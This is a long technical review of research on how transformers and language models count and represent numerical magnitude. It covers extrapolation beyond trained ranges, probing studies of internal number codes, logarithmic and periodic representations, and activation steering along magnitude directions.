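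Attention averages rather than adds, because its weights total one. A head that attends evenly to 50 tokens, 10 of which match, produces the proportion 0.2. It also produces 0.2 for 20 matches among 100 tokens, so a later layer that has learned to multiply by 50 would answer 10 both times. *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point with a sequence written twice in a row. The correct count doubles, but a layer without position encodings gives the same output.

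A head can instead attend only to the matching tokens. Each of the $c$ copies gets a weight of $1/c$, and a later layer has to turn that weight back into a count. The weight is a magnitude code that flattens quickly as $c$ grows, like the position signal from the causal mask.

| Count $c$ | Weight $1/c$ | Difference from the weight for $c+1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.167 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.0024 |
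| 40 | 0.025 | 0.0006 |

Going from a count of 40 to 41 changes the weight about 270 times less than going from 2 to 3. An error of 0.001 in the weight shifts the decoded count by about 0.4 at a count of 20 and by about 1.6 at a count of 40. In the ideal LSTM counter, every step is the same size.

### Two constructions and their limits

Yehudai and colleagues use these two signals to build transformers that count how often the last token occurs in the input. The first construction, a histogram, gives each kind of token its own axis, so the average of the token vectors contains each kind's share of the input. Multiplying these shares by the input length gives the counts, and a later layer selects the last token's count.

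The histogram requires a vector at least as wide as the vocabulary, but language models use narrower vectors. Qwen3-8B, for example, has vectors of width 4,096 and a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens. If the vocabulary is at least twice the width $d$, the vectors of some pair of tokens must overlap by at least $1/\sqrt{2d-1}$. At a width of 64, this bound is 0.089, so 50 copies of one token in the pair shift the count of the other by at least 4.4.

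The second construction uses the fraction $1/c$. Matching tokens get a score of $T$ and other tokens a score near 0. $T$ must be at least about $\log(2n)$, where $n$ is the length of the input, for the other tokens to change the result by less than half a count. For 50 tokens, this minimum is 4.6. If $T$ stays at 4.6 for 400 tokens, the other tokens could add as much as 4 to the count, which is a form of attention dilution.

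Yehudai and colleagues invert the fraction with four ReLU units for each possible count, so the layer must be wider for longer inputs. They also give a proof that any ReLU layer that does this needs a width proportional to $n$. The proof requires the layer's output to bend at least once every three counts, but the inequality behind this requirement fails for every count above 3. For example, the single line $y = 197.59 - 9720x$, applied to $x = 1/c$, is within 0.41 of the right count for every $c$ from 90 to 108. A straight piece near $c$ can cover about $2\sqrt c$ counts, so the whole curve needs about $\sqrt n$ pieces, or about 100 for inputs of 10,000 tokens. A layer of fixed width still has a limited range, but that range is much larger than the proof implies.

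The training data set a tighter limit. As noted earlier, a ReLU network continues in a straight line beyond its last bend. Suppose a layer inverts $1/c$ perfectly up to a count of 20 and then continues at the slope it has there. Its output is

$$\hat c = 40 - \frac{400}{c},$$

which is 26.7 for a count of 30, 30 for 40 and 36 for 100. It never exceeds 40, because the input shrinks towards zero instead of growing.

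Another of their theorems covers transformers of any depth. Take $N$ copies of one token, followed by either the same token or a very similar one. The right answers for the final token differ by about $N$, but the outputs can differ only by an amount that depends on the weights and on the distance between the two token vectors. For at least one of the two inputs, the error is therefore at least

$$\frac N2 - C,$$

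where $C$ doesn't depend on $N$. The proof treats repeated tokens as identical, so it leaves out position encodings. Without them, no transformer with fixed weights can count without limit.

### Training on 50 tokens and testing on 400

In the 2026 version of their paper, Yehudai and colleagues also trained small transformers to count. The training sequences had 50 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 32, and the test sequences had up to 400. The error rose sharply as soon as the input exceeded 50 tokens.

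This failure could come from the positions or the counts, and the experiment doesn't separate the two. The models used learned position tables, so every position past 50 had an untrained vector, which is enough on its own to disrupt a transformer. The counts also grew. With random tokens, each kind appears 1.6 times on average among 50 tokens and 12.5 times among 400, and counts that high practically never occur in the training data.

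The researchers also tested tokens that the model had never seen, by doubling the vocabulary to 64. With ordinary token vectors the model failed, because the new tokens' vectors were untrained. It recovered when each token's vector came from its numerical value on a single axis, or from a fixed set of random vectors that training didn't change. In both cases the absolute error stayed flat as the vocabulary grew. This shows generalization to new tokens but not to larger counts, because at a fixed length a larger vocabulary makes the average count smaller.

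### The number word that was never an answer

*Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively* (Chang and Bisk, 2024) separated several of these causes. They trained transformers with one, two or four layers to label each token in a row of identical letters with the count so far. They trained on counts up to 50 and tested on counts from 51 to 100. They started the position numbers at a random point in each training sequence to avoid untrained positions in the tests. Every number was a single token.

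Some training sequences also taught the order of the number words up to 100. The models learned that order perfectly, so they could produce 51 after 50. But they never correctly labeled a row of 51 to 100 letters with any of the five position encodings, although three of the encodings had allowed perfect accuracy up to 50.

One reason lies in the output. When the right answer is another number, the gradient of the usual loss on the score $z_{51}$ of the token "51" is

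$$\frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial z_{51}} = p_{51},$$

where $p_{51}$ is the probability that the model gives to "51". This is always positive, so every counting example pushes the score down a little. An unused row of a position table merely stays untrained, whereas here training actively teaches the model not to answer "51" when it counts. Even a perfect internal count of 51 would then produce the wrong label.

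In other versions of the task, the model gets some training on the larger labels. In the shifted-start version, the sequence begins with a number and the model counts on from there. If the sequence begins with 60, for example, the model labels the next letters 61, 62 and so on. Training covers every label up to 100 but never more than 50 letters, so only the count is new during testing. In the helper version, the model learns to count one letter up to 100 and another up to 50, then has to count the second letter past 50. In the modular version, the labels start again after every ten letters.

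The table shows the accuracy of four-layer transformers beyond 50 letters, for the best of five runs. The scalar encoding puts the position on one axis as a plain number.

| Task | No encoding | Sinusoids | Learned table | RoPE | Scalar | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain count, with number order taught | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | not reported |
| Shifted start | 46% | 49% | 52% | 99% | 84% | 100% |
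| Helper letter | 100% | 72% | 69% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Count modulo 10 | 12% | 100% | 100% | 12% | 12% | 100% |

Training the labels raised accuracy from zero to between 46 and 99 percent, so much of the failure in the plain task came from the output. The rest must come from the count or from combining it with the starting number. The scalar encoding, a magnitude code for position, was unreliable. Its best run reached 84 percent, but its median was 31 percent, compared with 97 percent for RoPE.

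Even RoPE succeeded only a short way past the trained range. Chang and Bisk trained more models with different limits and found that accuracy fell as the test sequences grew longer.

| Trained up to | Tested up to | Accuracy on new counts | Equivalent number of new counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 50 | 84.3% | 21 of 25 |
| 25 | 100 | 30.9% | 23 of 75 |
| 25 | 200 | 11.4% | 20 of 175 |
| 50 | 100 | 98.9% | 49 of 50 |
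| 50 | 200 | 22.1% | 33 of 150 |

When the correct answers were just past the trained range, the models trained on counts up to 25 all managed about 20 more counts, regardless of the test's length. None of the models quite doubled its trained range. Chang and Bisk know of no way for a transformer to solve this version of the task at all lengths.

A single-layer LSTM was perfect on all these tasks, and a simpler recurrent network was perfect on those in the table. This doesn't prove that either used an unlimited magnitude code. In the shifted-start task, a recurrent network can store the current number and move to the next one with each letter. Training covers each of these moves up to 100, so the state never leaves its trained range, and a place code would work just as well. A transformer can't do this, because it processes all the letters in parallel and doesn't receive its earlier answers.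 Chang and Bisk report no recurrent results for the plain count, where the new labels would again have been a problem.

Newer recurrent models did worse. On the shifted-start task, one-layer Mamba reached 8 percent accuracy and one-layer RWKV reached 29 percent. Chang and Bisk suspect that the cause is the simplified state updates that let these models train in parallel. RWKV also divides its running sum by the total of its weights, so it keeps an average, as attention does.

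On the modular task, models with sinusoids or a learned table used a periodic code, in which the internal vectors formed ten clusters, one for each remainder of the position divided by 10. Such a model can find the first letter and take the difference between the two remainders. Training included all ten answers and, because the starting points were random, the later positions too. RoPE failed this task even on trained lengths. It changes only the attention weights, and any weighted average of identical vectors is the same vector.

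In a final task, the sequences grew to 100 tokens but no kind of token appeared more than ten times. Four-layer models reached 100 percent accuracy whether they had no position encodings, sinusoidal encodings or a learned table of encodings. Chang and Bisk suggest that these models compute $1/n$ and $k/n$, where $k$ is the count and $n$ the number of tokens so far, and recover $k$ from the two. Transformers can therefore count in longer inputs than they were trained on if the count itself stays within the trained range.

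### Counts that don't reach the answer

Large language models also miscount short lists, although numbers such as 8 or 12 must have been correct answers many times in their training. In 2026, several studies looked for the correct count inside models that had answered incorrectly. The three discussed here used probes on counts of at most 15, in models whose trained range of counts is unknown. They therefore examine how models turn an internal count into an answer at familiar sizes, and don't test extrapolation.

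Garcia (2026), in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, gave models short passages and asked how many animals of one kind appeared. When Qwen3-8B could answer only with a digit from 1 to 9, it was right 13.7 percent of the time, close to chance. A linear probe on its internal vectors, with its output rounded to the nearest whole number, was right 98.7 percent of the time.

Garcia attributes the gap to a mismatch between the probe's direction and the output weights. The output layer scores each token with a separate row of weights, and the probe's direction was almost perpendicular to the rows for the digits. The cosines were at most 0.032 in absolute value, about what random directions would give. Garcia argues that digits mostly appear in dates, numbered lists and similar contexts, so little in training would align their rows with a count.

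The cosines are weaker evidence than they seem, because a small alignment can evidently support many right answers. After Garcia retrained the digit rows on counting examples, accuracy rose from about 25 to 51.5 percent, though the cosine was still only 0.028.

Changing the weights gives better evidence. Retraining only the output rows for the nine digits raised next-token accuracy to about 60 percent, whether the model chose among digits or the whole vocabulary. But when the model wrote its answer freely, accuracy fell from 7.2 percent to zero. Training small changes to the attention heads' query and value weights gave 83.1 percent accuracy in free writing, averaged over a mix of counting and addition tasks. So the output rows explain part of the failure, and the way attention passes the count forward explains more. The failure also depends strongly on the prompt, since the unmodified model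 chose the right digit 88.7 percent of the time on more varied everyday passages.

*Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (Venkatesh, 2026) tested models on counting copies of one word. For ten copies of "apple" separated by spaces, Llama-3.2-1B answered 8 and Llama-3.2-3B answered 14, every time. Probes predicted the correct count almost perfectly at nearly every layer. In the smaller model, the wrong answer took over in the part of layer 14 (of 16) that works on each token separately.

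Removing that part's output changed some answers but corrected none. For 12 and 15 copies, for example, the answer changed from 8 to 16. In the larger model, replacing the corresponding part's output with an average from other lists gave the right answer for 8, 9 and 11 copies, but not for 10, 12 or 15. Putting commas between the words was enough to make this model count ten copies correctly.

Position could explain the probe results more simply. Venkatesh used a single prompt for each count, and every extra "apple" moved the end of the prompt one position further along. A probe that read only position would have done just as well, so the results don't establish that these models kept a separate count of the word.

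*List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seven chat models could count the items in lists of 3 to 15. On lists of common words, Qwen 2.5-32B was always right for 10 items but only 5 percent of the time for 11, which it tended to count as 12. Llama 3.1-70B usually answered too low. When the answer was wrong, a probe still recovered the true length in 85 to 96 percent of cases, compared with about 7 percent for probes trained on shuffled labels. When three of the models had to write out the items before the total, they were right at least 97 percent of the time.

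Ait Hou and colleagues also tested how far the probe's direction extends. They fitted a probe to lists of 3 to 10 items and applied it to lists of 11 to 15. It was never right, and its average prediction levelled off near 9.9 at every layer they show. When they instead fitted the probe to every length except the one being tested, it was right more than 70 percent of the time for lengths from 11 to 14. The code therefore supports interpolation, but a line fitted to short lists doesn't continue to longer ones. A curved code, like the one for characters in a line, would be expected to give this result. Although the longer lists were outside the range the first probe was fitted to, they were probably within the model's own trained range.

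### Counting stones past 49

Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, trained their own model, so they knew which counts were in its training data. The model learned to count up to 99 marked characters in text and up to 49 black stones in pictures of a Go board. Every text had 361 characters and every board had 361 points, so larger counts didn't make the input longer or introduce positions that were absent from training.

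The model counted stones perfectly up to 49, but its accuracy was zero from 50 onwards. It still counted perfectly in text up to 99, and its accuracy there dropped sharply at 100. On boards with 50 or more stones, its answers tended to be 49, a small number such as 5 or 6, or empty.

To test whether the picture still contained the right number, Pang and colleagues trained a probe to detect a black stone at a single point, using boards with at most 49 stones. They applied it to all 361 points and added up the detections. The total was correct up to 120 stones. Masking up to five of the detected stones lowered the model's answer by exactly the number masked, so the model uses these detections, at least on familiar boards. Because the researchers did the adding, the probe shows that the model detects every stone but doesn't show whether it forms a total above 49.

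A comparison task is better evidence for an internal total. The model had to say whether the number of stones on a board matched the number of characters in a text. It was trained on boards with at most 49 stones. On boards with 50 to 99, it was right more than 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing, but accuracy started to fall around the middle of that range. From 100 onwards, where the text counts were also new, it did no better than guessing. The model therefore had some information about quantity beyond the trained range when it only had to answer "True" or "False". A rough estimate could produce this accuracy, so the result doesn't show that the model had an exact count.

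Pang and colleagues conclude that the model has separate number codes for pictures and text, with no link between them for unseen quantities. As evidence, they report that the attention heads most important for counting stones and those for counting characters didn't overlap in 74 percent of cases. A simpler explanation, based on the loss function, could apply even if the two codes were the same. Every training example with a picture had an answer of at most 49, so training lowered the scores of all larger numbers whenever a picture was present. The text examples kept those numbers available for text. Chang and Bisk's models had the same problem with 51, a word they could produce in a list of numbers but had never given as a count.

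## Can the size of a number be read outside the range a probe was fitted on?

In counting tasks, a model has to build up a quantity from many tokens. A numeral such as "570" gives the quantity directly, so researchers can fit a probe to a model's vectors for numerals and check whether it predicts their values. They nearly always test the probe on numbers left out of the fit, but if those numbers are scattered among the fitted ones, the test measures interpolation, not extrapolation.

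### Word vectors in 2019

Wallace, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Do NLP Models Know Numbers?*, ran both kinds of test on the word vectors of the time. Word2vec and GloVe give each word one fixed vector. ELMo builds its vectors from characters, and BERT from pieces of words. The researchers also trained two small character networks together with the probe.

In one task, the probe was trained on a random 80 percent of the whole numbers from 0 to 999 and had to predict the values of the rest. In a second task, it had to pick the largest of five numbers of similar size. The extrapolation version of the second task trained the probe on numbers up to 150 and tested it on larger ones.

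| Vectors | Typical error, 0–999 | Largest of five, within 0–99 | Largest of five, 151–160 | Largest of five, 151–200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 293 | 16% | 17% | 15% |
| Word2vec | 18.8 | 90% | 14% | 11% |
| GloVe | 13.8 | 90% | 19% | 21% |
| BERT | 29.0 | 95% | 35% | 14% |
| ELMo | 13.5 | 98% | 65% | 38% |
| Character network (convolutional) | 4.9 | 97% | 81% | 73% |
| Character network (LSTM) | 8.7 | 98% | 88% | 82% |

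Always answering the average would give an error of 289 in the first task, and guessing would score 20 percent in the second. Word2vec and GloVe therefore did well inside the range but no better than guessing just beyond it. Unfamiliar outputs can't explain the drop, because the answer is always one of five places in the list. The character networks held up best, perhaps because the numbers from 151 to 199 only recombine digits that had already appeared in each position in training.

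In the hardest test, the probe learned from 80 percent of the numbers between −500 and 500 and then had to predict values between −2,000 and 2,000. It failed with all six kinds of vector, but in different ways. For example, its answers mostly fell as the numbers rose with word2vec, while they usually stayed near the largest value it had trained on with BERT.

The same weakness appeared in a question-answering system that used GloVe and a character network. On questions about the largest or smallest number in a passage, it scored 67.7 out of 100. When Wallace and colleagues multiplied the numbers in each passage by a random factor between 11 and 100, the score fell to 32.0. Training on passages with altered numbers helped considerably, but by widening the trained range.

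Some of the error may come from the probes themselves. A probe given the logarithm of the number instead of a word vector had a typical error of 276 between 0 and 9,999, compared with 12 for the convolutional character network. A readout can be inaccurate even when its input is a perfect magnitude code, as Trask and colleagues found with networks that had to return a number.

### A probe can miss a straight code

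Ait Hou and colleagues fitted a probe to short lists, and its output levelled off on longer ones, much like that of the probe for BERT. They conclude that the model has no single direction along which the count continues without limit.

The test doesn't establish that much, because a probe can fail beyond its range even when the activations contain a perfect magnitude code. Suppose the activations for lengths 1 to 20 contain a ramp with the value $rn$ and also a one-hot place code. Many sets of weights then read every trained length exactly. Ridge regression, a common way to fit probes, prefers small weights. With a very small penalty, it gives the ramp the weight

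$$w = \frac{2870\,r}{1+2870\,r^2},$$

where 2870 is the sum of the squares from 1 to 20. The place code makes up the difference at trained lengths but adds nothing at 30. If the ramp reaches 1 at length 20, the probe reads 26.3 at length 30. If the ramp is ten times weaker, the probe reads only 2.0, although the ramp is just as straight.

The list-counting probe levelled off instead of falling towards zero, so the activations it read must differ from those in this example. But the same doubt applies, since the probe may have relied on directions that vary only within the fitted range. It would be fairer to fit a probe to a single candidate direction and test that direction on longer lists.

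### Probes for the logarithm of a number

Current models contain much more precise information about numbers than the vectors of 2019. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) fitted linear probes to open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The probes predicted the base-2 logarithm of a number, which rises by 1 each time the number doubles. On synthetic questions such as whether $5.7\times10^2$ or 580 is larger, a probe on Mistral-7B had an R-squared above 0.998 and a median error of 2.3 percent. On numbers in scientific papers, the R-squared was 0.51 and the median error was 19 percent.

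Neither result tests extrapolation. The synthetic numbers had 2 to 9 digits in both the fitted and the held-out data, and the numbers from papers came from one random sample.

The R-squared of 0.998 is also less impressive than it looks, because the numbers span eight orders of magnitude. If they are spread evenly within each length, predicting from digit count alone would already give an R-squared of about 0.99. The small median error shows that the probe recovers more than digit count. But the R-squared is still compatible with a root-mean-square error of about 27 percent, which could come from a few large misses among many small ones.

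The probe's direction also depends on how the number is written. A probe fitted to ordinary decimals had an R-squared of 0.56 on scientific notation, and one fitted to scientific notation had 0.34 on decimals. Both notations covered the same range of sizes, so the probes transferred poorly even within the range they were fitted on.

Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, measured distances between the vectors for 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 in Llama-3-8B instead of fitting a readout. The difference between two numbers' logarithms explained 83 to 88 percent of the variance in distance at the best layers, while the difference between the numbers themselves explained 14 to 32 percent. *Number Representations in LLMs* (2025) also reports a compressed number line. Other researchers had found a linear code with probes, but Cacioli argues that the findings agree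 because a logarithmic curve is nearly straight over short stretches.

### What a logarithmic code keeps and what it loses

A logarithmic code keeps numbers in the right order beyond the fitted range, since the logarithm of 30 is larger than that of 20. It makes the readout less precise but shortens the distance the readout has to extrapolate. On a logarithmic scale, 1,000 is only 2.3 times as far from 1 as 20 is.

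If a code stores $\log_2 n$ and a readout has a typical error of 0.033 in that logarithm, converting the logarithm back into a number gives an error of about 2.3 percent, which matches the median error in Mistral-7B.

| Number $n$ | $\log_2 n$ | Step to $n+1$ in the code | Typical error in $n$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.32 | 0.070 | 0.5 |
| 30 | 4.91 | 0.047 | 0.7 |
| 570 | 9.15 | 0.0025 | 13 |
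| 1,000 | 9.97 | 0.0014 | 23 |

The error on the logarithmic scale stays the same, but the steps between neighbouring numbers shrink, so the typical error exceeds 1 above about 43. The readout can still easily distinguish 570 from 1,000, but it can't reliably distinguish 570 from 580, which are only 0.025 apart in the code. Psychologists call this pattern Weber's law, in which the smallest detectable difference is a fixed share of the quantity.

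An error in the fitted slope also matters more with a logarithmic code. Suppose a readout is correct at 10 but its slope is 2 percent too steep. With a linear code, it reads 1,000 as about 1,020. With a logarithmic code, its estimate is too large by a factor of $(1000/10)^{0.02}$, so it reads 1,000 as about 1,096.

Yuchi and colleagues observed this loss of precision within the fitted range. When they compared two numbers by the values their probes gave, accuracy dropped once the numbers differed by less than a factor of two, and fell to chance when they differed by less than about 15 percent. A separate classifier, fitted to the vector at the end of the question, picked the larger number at least 93 percent of the time in every open model. For four of the seven models, it was much better than the probes on close pairs, so those models probably compare the numbers without relying on the coarse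 size code. When the models answered in words, they were right only 50 to 70 percent of the time.

One explanation for logarithmic codes is that small numbers are common in text. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, consider a single coordinate $\phi(n)$ between 0 and 1 with a fixed amount of noise. The number of levels that a readout can tell apart near $n$ is proportional to the slope $\phi'(n)$. If $p(n)$ is the frequency of each number, the best code maximizes

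$$\int p(n)\,\log \phi'(n)\,dn \quad\text{subject to}\quad \int \phi'(n)\,dn = 1,$$

and the solution is $\phi'(n)\propto p(n)$. Frequent numbers get more room. When frequency falls as $1/n$, the coordinate is a logarithm.

Cacioli counted six million whole numbers in web text and found that their frequency falls as $n^{-0.77}$. With that exponent, the formula gives a coordinate that grows as $n^{0.23}$, which is less compressed than a logarithm. The models' codes were closer to a logarithm, with a fitted exponent of 0.01, so the frequencies don't fully explain the codes' shape.

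Wu and colleagues don't discuss what the derivation implies for numbers that never occur in training. For these numbers, $p(n)$ is zero, so the slope of the best code is also zero. The coordinate therefore has the same value for all numbers above the largest trained one. Even if a code that is optimal for the training data follows a logarithm up to that point, there is no reason to expect it to extrapolate.

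### Probes built from waves

A linear probe has to be accurate to within half a unit to identify a whole number. Over the range from 0 to 999, that is 0.05 percent of the range. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, got much better results with a probe that expects a periodic code. It gives each candidate number $n$ the score

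$$(W_{\text{out}}\,s_n)\cdot(W_{\text{in}}\,x),$$

where $x$ is the model's vector, $s_n$ is a fixed list of sines and cosines of $n$, and training sets the two matrices. The candidate with the highest score is the answer. Waves with short periods separate neighbouring numbers, while those with long periods show roughly where on the range a number lies.

The researchers used models that have a separate token for every number from 0 to 999. They fitted the probe on 95 percent of these tokens and tested it on the rest, repeating this until each token had been held out once. The wave probe was nearly perfect on most models and almost always beat the linear, logarithmic and binary probes. The exception was OLMo 2 32B, whose number vectors show little of the wave pattern, although it adds and subtracts with an error rate below 0.4 percent.

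These tests measure interpolation, because the held-out tokens were scattered among the fitted ones. The two ends of the range come closest to extrapolation, since 0 and 999 have neighbours on only one side. In Llama 3 1B, the probe misread only 0, 4, 977 and 999. The errors at both ends may hint that the probe would be less reliable outside the range, but two cases in one model are very little evidence.

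A follow-up, *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025), extended the method to every layer and to ordinary text. Wave probes identified more than 90 percent of held-out numbers in most cases. Probes fitted on ordinary text also worked on synthetic arithmetic prompts, but those fitted on synthetic prompts worked poorly on ordinary text. The held-out numbers were again between 0 and 999. The probes read each token of a larger number separately, so they never had to recover a value above 999.

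Researchers could easily test extrapolation by fitting the wave probe on the tokens from 0 to 799 and evaluating it on 800 to 999. This is possible because a formula gives the waves for every candidate number, including those left out of the fit. On the held-out numbers, the slowest waves would take values that did not occur during fitting, as slow rotary pairs do on inputs longer than those in training.

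### Ramps and bumps in single neurons

Wu and colleagues also recorded neurons in 17 models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters, using the input "The number is $n$" for each number from 1 to 40. In every model, the activity of the best neuron correlated with the number on held-out numbers, with correlations between 0.68 and 0.98. The held-out numbers were chosen at random from the same 40, so this was also interpolation.

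When the researchers ranked neurons by linear correlation with the number, all the top neurons were ramps. The ranking guaranteed this, because a bump centred in the middle of the range has a correlation of about zero. When they ranked neurons by how well a parabola fitted, bumps appeared in every model. Bumps made up 17 to 43 percent of the 30 best-tuned neurons in the four Llama models, but five of the seven Qwen models had none among their 30.

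The parabola test can also mistake a ramp for a bump. Wu and colleagues counted a neuron as a bump if a parabola with a peak inside the range explained at least 15 points more of the variance than a line did. For a neuron whose activity is exactly $\log n$, the best-fitting parabola peaks at 34 and explains 12 points more than a line, which is below the threshold. For a ramp that levels off as $1-e^{-n/10}$, the gain is more than 17 points, so the neuron could pass as a bump although its activity never falls. As noted earlier, a bump centred beyond 40 can pass as a ramp. Recording the same neurons up to 100 would separate many of these cases.

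Some of the bump neurons seem to respond to the number and not just to one token. In the Llama, Phi and Mistral models, the average correlation between a bump neuron's responses to digits and to number words was 0.59 to 0.70, compared with 0.30 to 0.51 for random neurons.

### Whole countries and centuries held out

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, fitted linear probes to the vectors that Llama 2 models produced for names of places, people and works, and for news headlines. The probes predicted a location or a date. In addition to using a random split, they ran tests that left one whole block at a time, such as a country or a century, out of the probe's training data.

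They did this to rule out a kind of place code in which the model has one yes-or-no feature for each country and the probe weights each feature by that country's latitude. Such a probe would have no useful weight for a country it wasn't fitted on.

The table gives the results for the largest model. The error is the share of other items that the probe placed closer to the right answer than it placed the item itself. An error of 0.5 is chance level.

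| Data | Block left out | Error with the block included | Error with the block left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | a country | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| Places in the US | a state | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| Places in New York | a borough | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures | a century | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books | a decade | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| News headlines | a year | 0.182 | 0.200 |

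For places, the error rose clearly but usually stayed well below chance. The probes tended to put a country left out of the fit in the right direction but at the wrong coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark take this as weak evidence that the model has a map of its own, which the probe has to convert into latitude and longitude.

The results for dates look better, but they provide little evidence about extrapolation. The historical figures span 30 centuries, 28 of which lie between centuries the probe was fitted on. The songs, films and books span seven decades, five of which lie between fitted decades. The published averages don't separate the first and last centuries and decades from the rest.

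The measure could also miss a failure at the end of the range. If the probe dated every song from the missing 2010s to 2009, it would place few other songs nearer to the true date of a song from 2015. The error would therefore stay low even though the probe's predictions stopped at the edge of its fitted range. The average error in years for the 2010s alone would reveal this.

*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) has since called the New York result into question. It reproduced the original score for the smallest model and found that clues in the wording of the names could explain scores at that level.

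### Pushing activations along a magnitude direction

Researchers have also changed such codes directly, by moving activations along a single direction linked to a property such as birth year (*Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, 2024). This changed the models' answers accordingly but had large side effects on other properties. It remained unclear whether moving activations by a given distance adds a fixed amount to the answer or shifts it relative to the values typical of that property. If the shift is relative, moving activations past their usual range may not produce an unusually large number.

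Gurnee and Tegmark tried something similar with one neuron in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, whose activity correlated with the release dates of songs, films and books. They fixed the neuron's activity at a range of values while the model completed prompts ending in "was written in 19". This changed the predicted decade in all three examples. But because the prompts already included the "19", even an extreme value could not have produced a date after 1999.

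A direction that a probe can read well may have little influence on the model's answer. Cacioli shifted activations along a log-magnitude direction while Llama-3-8B compared quantities such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". In an early layer, the shift had four times the effect of one along a random direction, but changed the answer's probability by only 2.8 percentage points. In a late layer, where distances between numbers followed the logarithm best, it had barely more effect than a random shift. Cacioli fitted the direction to 26 numbers in a 4,096-dimensional space, where many directions fit perfectly, so another of these directions might have had more effect.

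When a code is curved, moving activations in a straight line can distort a model's predictions even between known values. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports an experiment on a model whose predictions were spread around an average of 300. Pushing the activations in a straight line towards those for 700 moved the average to 500 but made the predictions much more spread out. Moving along the curve of natural activations kept the spread about the same. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) describes the same contrast for days of the week. If two points lie a third of the way round a circle from each other, their midpoint is half as far from the centre as they are. The curve-following methods in both papers need natural activations on either side of the target, and there are none past the largest known value.

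A stronger push doesn't always have a larger effect. In experiments on concepts such as Paris, Wu and colleagues varied the push from a quarter to eight times the size of the activation vector. The effect grew with the strength of the push at first, then declined as the model's output deteriorated. Normalization limits large values, so it would also limit a strong push along a magnitude direction, however straight the code is.

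## What happens when numerals grow longer than those seen in training?

In the counting experiments, a number such as 51 was a separate token that had never been a correct answer in training. Longer numerals, by contrast, usually need no new tokens. If a model uses one token per digit, every digit in 4,725 has already appeared in shorter training numbers, and only the thousands place is new. Many models use one token for up to three digits. They have about 1,000 number tokens instead of ten, but 725,618,340 still consists of three familiar tokens.

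As numbers get larger, a numeral gains places, each still holding one of ten digits, whereas a magnitude code moves further along its line.

### An addition with one digit too many

Suppose a model has learned to add numbers of up to three digits and is then given 4,725 + 2,618. It treats each digit as a token and writes every number with the units digit first, so each carry can be computed before the digit that depends on it. In the usual order, the first digit of the answer can depend on the last digits of the numbers being added, as in 4,445 + 5,555.

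| Place | Calculation | Digit written | Carry | Position from which the model writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 5 + 8 = 13 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| Tens | 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Hundreds | 7 + 6 = 13 | 3 | 1 | 11 |
| Thousands | 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 | 7 | 0 | 12, unused in training |

All four calculations use familiar digits and carries. Three-digit problems fill positions 0 to 11, counting one token for each digit and sign, so if the model uses a learned position table, the thousands step starts from an untrained row. The model has also never had to add two digits in the thousands place, because when three-digit sums reach that place, they do so only through a carried 1.

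A relative scheme can go wrong from the first step, where finding the right two digits is harder for the model than adding them. When both numbers have $d$ digits, the two digits to add are $2d+1$ and $d$ tokens back from the token at which the model writes. These distances are 7 and 3 for three-digit numbers but 9 and 4 for four-digit numbers. If a head still attended 7 and 3 tokens back, the model would begin by adding the 7 of 4,725 to the 1 of 2,618.

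### Which remainders a model represents

The last digit of a whole number determines its remainder when divided by 2, 5 or 10, however large the number is. If $n = 10q + r$, where $r$ is the last digit, then 2, 5 and 10 all divide $10q$, so these remainders depend only on $r$. A code for $r$ is periodic with period 10, and every whole number has one of its ten states. The codes for two numbers are enough to find the last digit of their sum. But the code is the same for 347 and 9,000,347, so it can't show which of two numbers is larger.

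In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for such codes in eight language models. They fitted linear probes to the vectors of numbers that have their own token. In most of the models, these include all or nearly all of the numbers from 0 to 999. Each token is a separate symbol, so nothing in the input shows that 347 ends in 7. The table gives the probes' accuracy for six of the models, scaled so that 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

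| Model | Parameters | By 2, 5 or 10 (lowest) | By 3 | By 7 | By 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.3 billion | 99.7 | 34.3 | −7.1 | −2.9 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 98.4 | −10.4 | −12.8 | −8.7 |
| Mamba-2.8B | 2.8 billion | 99.8 | 99.4 | 5.7 | 30.6 |
| Falcon-Mamba-7B | 7 billion | 100 | 48.5 | −8.1 | 3.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 8 billion | 100 | 99.8 | −10.2 | 10.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 99.8 | 98.8 | 84.4 | 92.0 |

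Remainders after division by 3 become clear in some models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Factors other than size also matter, because the 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba does far better than the larger Falcon-Mamba. Remainders after division by 7 and 9 are clear only in DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. The comparison includes no models between 8 and 671 billion parameters, so it doesn't show at what size these remainders emerge.

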